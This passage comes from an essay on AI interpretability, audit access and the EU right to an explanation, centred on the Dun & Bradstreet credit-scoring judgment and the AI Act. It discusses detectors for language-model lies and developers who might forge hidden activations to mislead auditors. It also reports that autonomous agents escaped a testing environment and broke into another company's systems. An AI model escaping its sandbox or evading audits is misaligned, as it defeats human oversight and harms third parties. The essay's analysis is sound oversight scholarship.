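| Did the developer report the classifier's answer to this input, or to another one? | About 0.50 | 0.08 from the raw output score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first |
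| Is a language model's reply a lie? | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.13 on average from the layer nearest the output, and 0.01 or less from each deeper one |

An auditor can measure the gap between two groups from the outputs alone, because it is a difference between average outputs. But outputs alone may not expose a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know what the XOR network computes asks for its output on (1, 1), and the developer reports 1, which is really the output for (0, 1). The auditor can't tell from that number that the report is false. If the developer must also supply the hidden layer from the same run, h1 will be 1, and an auditor who has learned that h1 counts the inputs that are 1 will notice that it should be 2. The developer could forge h1 as well, but Goyal and colleagues expect consistent activations across many layers to be harder to fake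 than one output.

More training data can sometimes partly make up for less access to a model. Lie detectors with access to one hidden layer and 100 training transcripts scored 0.92, while those with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. A company that refuses to expose its model's activations could therefore make up for much of the loss by providing more data. But the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, and more data or deeper access sometimes lowered it further. Auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well detectors would work in an audit.

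These experiments don't support a general rule that more access makes a better audit. He and colleagues showed that whether anyone can establish a claim about a mechanism depends on which experiments they can run. An auditor's contract should therefore start from the claim the auditor has to check.

Actual contracts provide much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model.

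Even serious incidents haven't given outside investigators much more access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

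### What a refused customer is entitled to know

In the European Union, people affected by a decision have a legal right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, said what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

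Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision of this kind can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

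The Court of Justice took a different view. It read the "logic involved" as the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach the result, and it required the company to explain them in a concise and intelligible form. Merely handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step in detail does not meet this requirement. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can give their view of the decision and contest it, and they can't do either unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must provide this explanation even when the system is complex.

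So the explanation has to be both true to the system and short enough to follow, which Gilpin and colleagues found hard to achieve. As a way to do both, the Court suggested that a national court could accept, for a credit profile like CK's, a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion.

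Such counterfactual statements are easy to understand, and a company can produce them by rerunning the system with altered data, but they reveal little about the system's procedure. Suppose a company used the XOR network to decide on phone contracts, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and refused a customer whose data were (1, 1). The company could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her if either value had been 0. This is true of both the counting network and the differencing network, so she can't tell from it which procedure the company applied. The statement could also mislead her into changing both values to 0, and the company would then refuse her again.

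Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance like this.

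As a result, the customer needs a short account she can act on, while the judge may need the formula and other customers' records to check that the account is true. Zednik had read the GDPR as entitling people to know which factors contributed to a decision but not how the system calculated it. The Court's phrase "procedure and principles" seems to go further, and Dun & Bradstreet now has to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable result if that result did differ from the score it gave CK.

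Two articles of the EU's AI Act add duties that correspond to other rows of the table, though neither entitles anyone to a model's weights. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions and to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 covers people affected by decisions based on a high-risk system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

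An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 covers only systems on the high-risk list, so the delay probably affects it too.

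### Could we get what we want without looking inside?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability. As Beisbart and Räz summarise the argument, people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying their use of a model, detecting discrimination, or combining a model's predictions with human judgement. These aims can be stated without mentioning interpretability, so people should pursue them directly. On this view, someone worried about discrimination should compare outcomes for different groups, and someone worried about reliability should test the system on cases with known answers.

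Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick, because interpretability may be valuable in itself, and even if it isn't, it may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. The claim about intrinsic value is weak by their own account. They concede elsewhere in the paper that people try to understand only the phenomena they find worth studying, and these may not include a bank's scoring model.

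Money is a better comparison because people can usefully save it before they know what they will need to buy, and an understanding of a system's workings is similarly useful before anyone knows what will go wrong. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, but finding the neurons behind it made similar mistakes predictable. Unlike money that changes hands, however, an engineer's understanding of a network doesn't pass to the applicant whom the network rejected.

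Krishnan's argument fits the fairness task that Goyal and colleagues studied, where an auditor who could see only outputs did nearly as well as one who could see everything. It fits the manipulation task badly, because testing outputs doesn't help if the developer can substitute one answer for another. In the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma, the hospital could not have learned about the more aggressive treatment from the model's outputs or its weights.

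Beisbart and Räz also suggest that the right to an explanation is really about justification. A rejected applicant wants to know the reasons that justify the decision, which doesn't require a full account of how the model works. They add that justification still requires some explanation of the decision. Otherwise a bank could offer respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the result. The words "actually applied" in the Court's judgment are meant to prevent this.

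### Seeing a system and having power over it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, supports their criticism. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, and the ruling became final. The company gave her nothing further, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told her enough. In February 2025, courts were still working out what she was entitled to be told.

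In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency both promise to empower people but leave them dependent on others. A counterfactual explanation shows a loan applicant how to meet the lender's criteria but gives her no say in whether those criteria are good. Publishing the whole system mainly helps people who can afford an expert to read it. Pamuk prefers explanations that help the public scrutinise how governments use such systems.

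What recipients can do with an explanation depends on powers that the explanation itself doesn't give them. An engineer can change the model, and a regulator can impose a penalty. CK has a right under the GDPR to have a person reconsider a fully automated decision. Without that right, even a complete account of her score would leave her with few options other than looking for another phone company.
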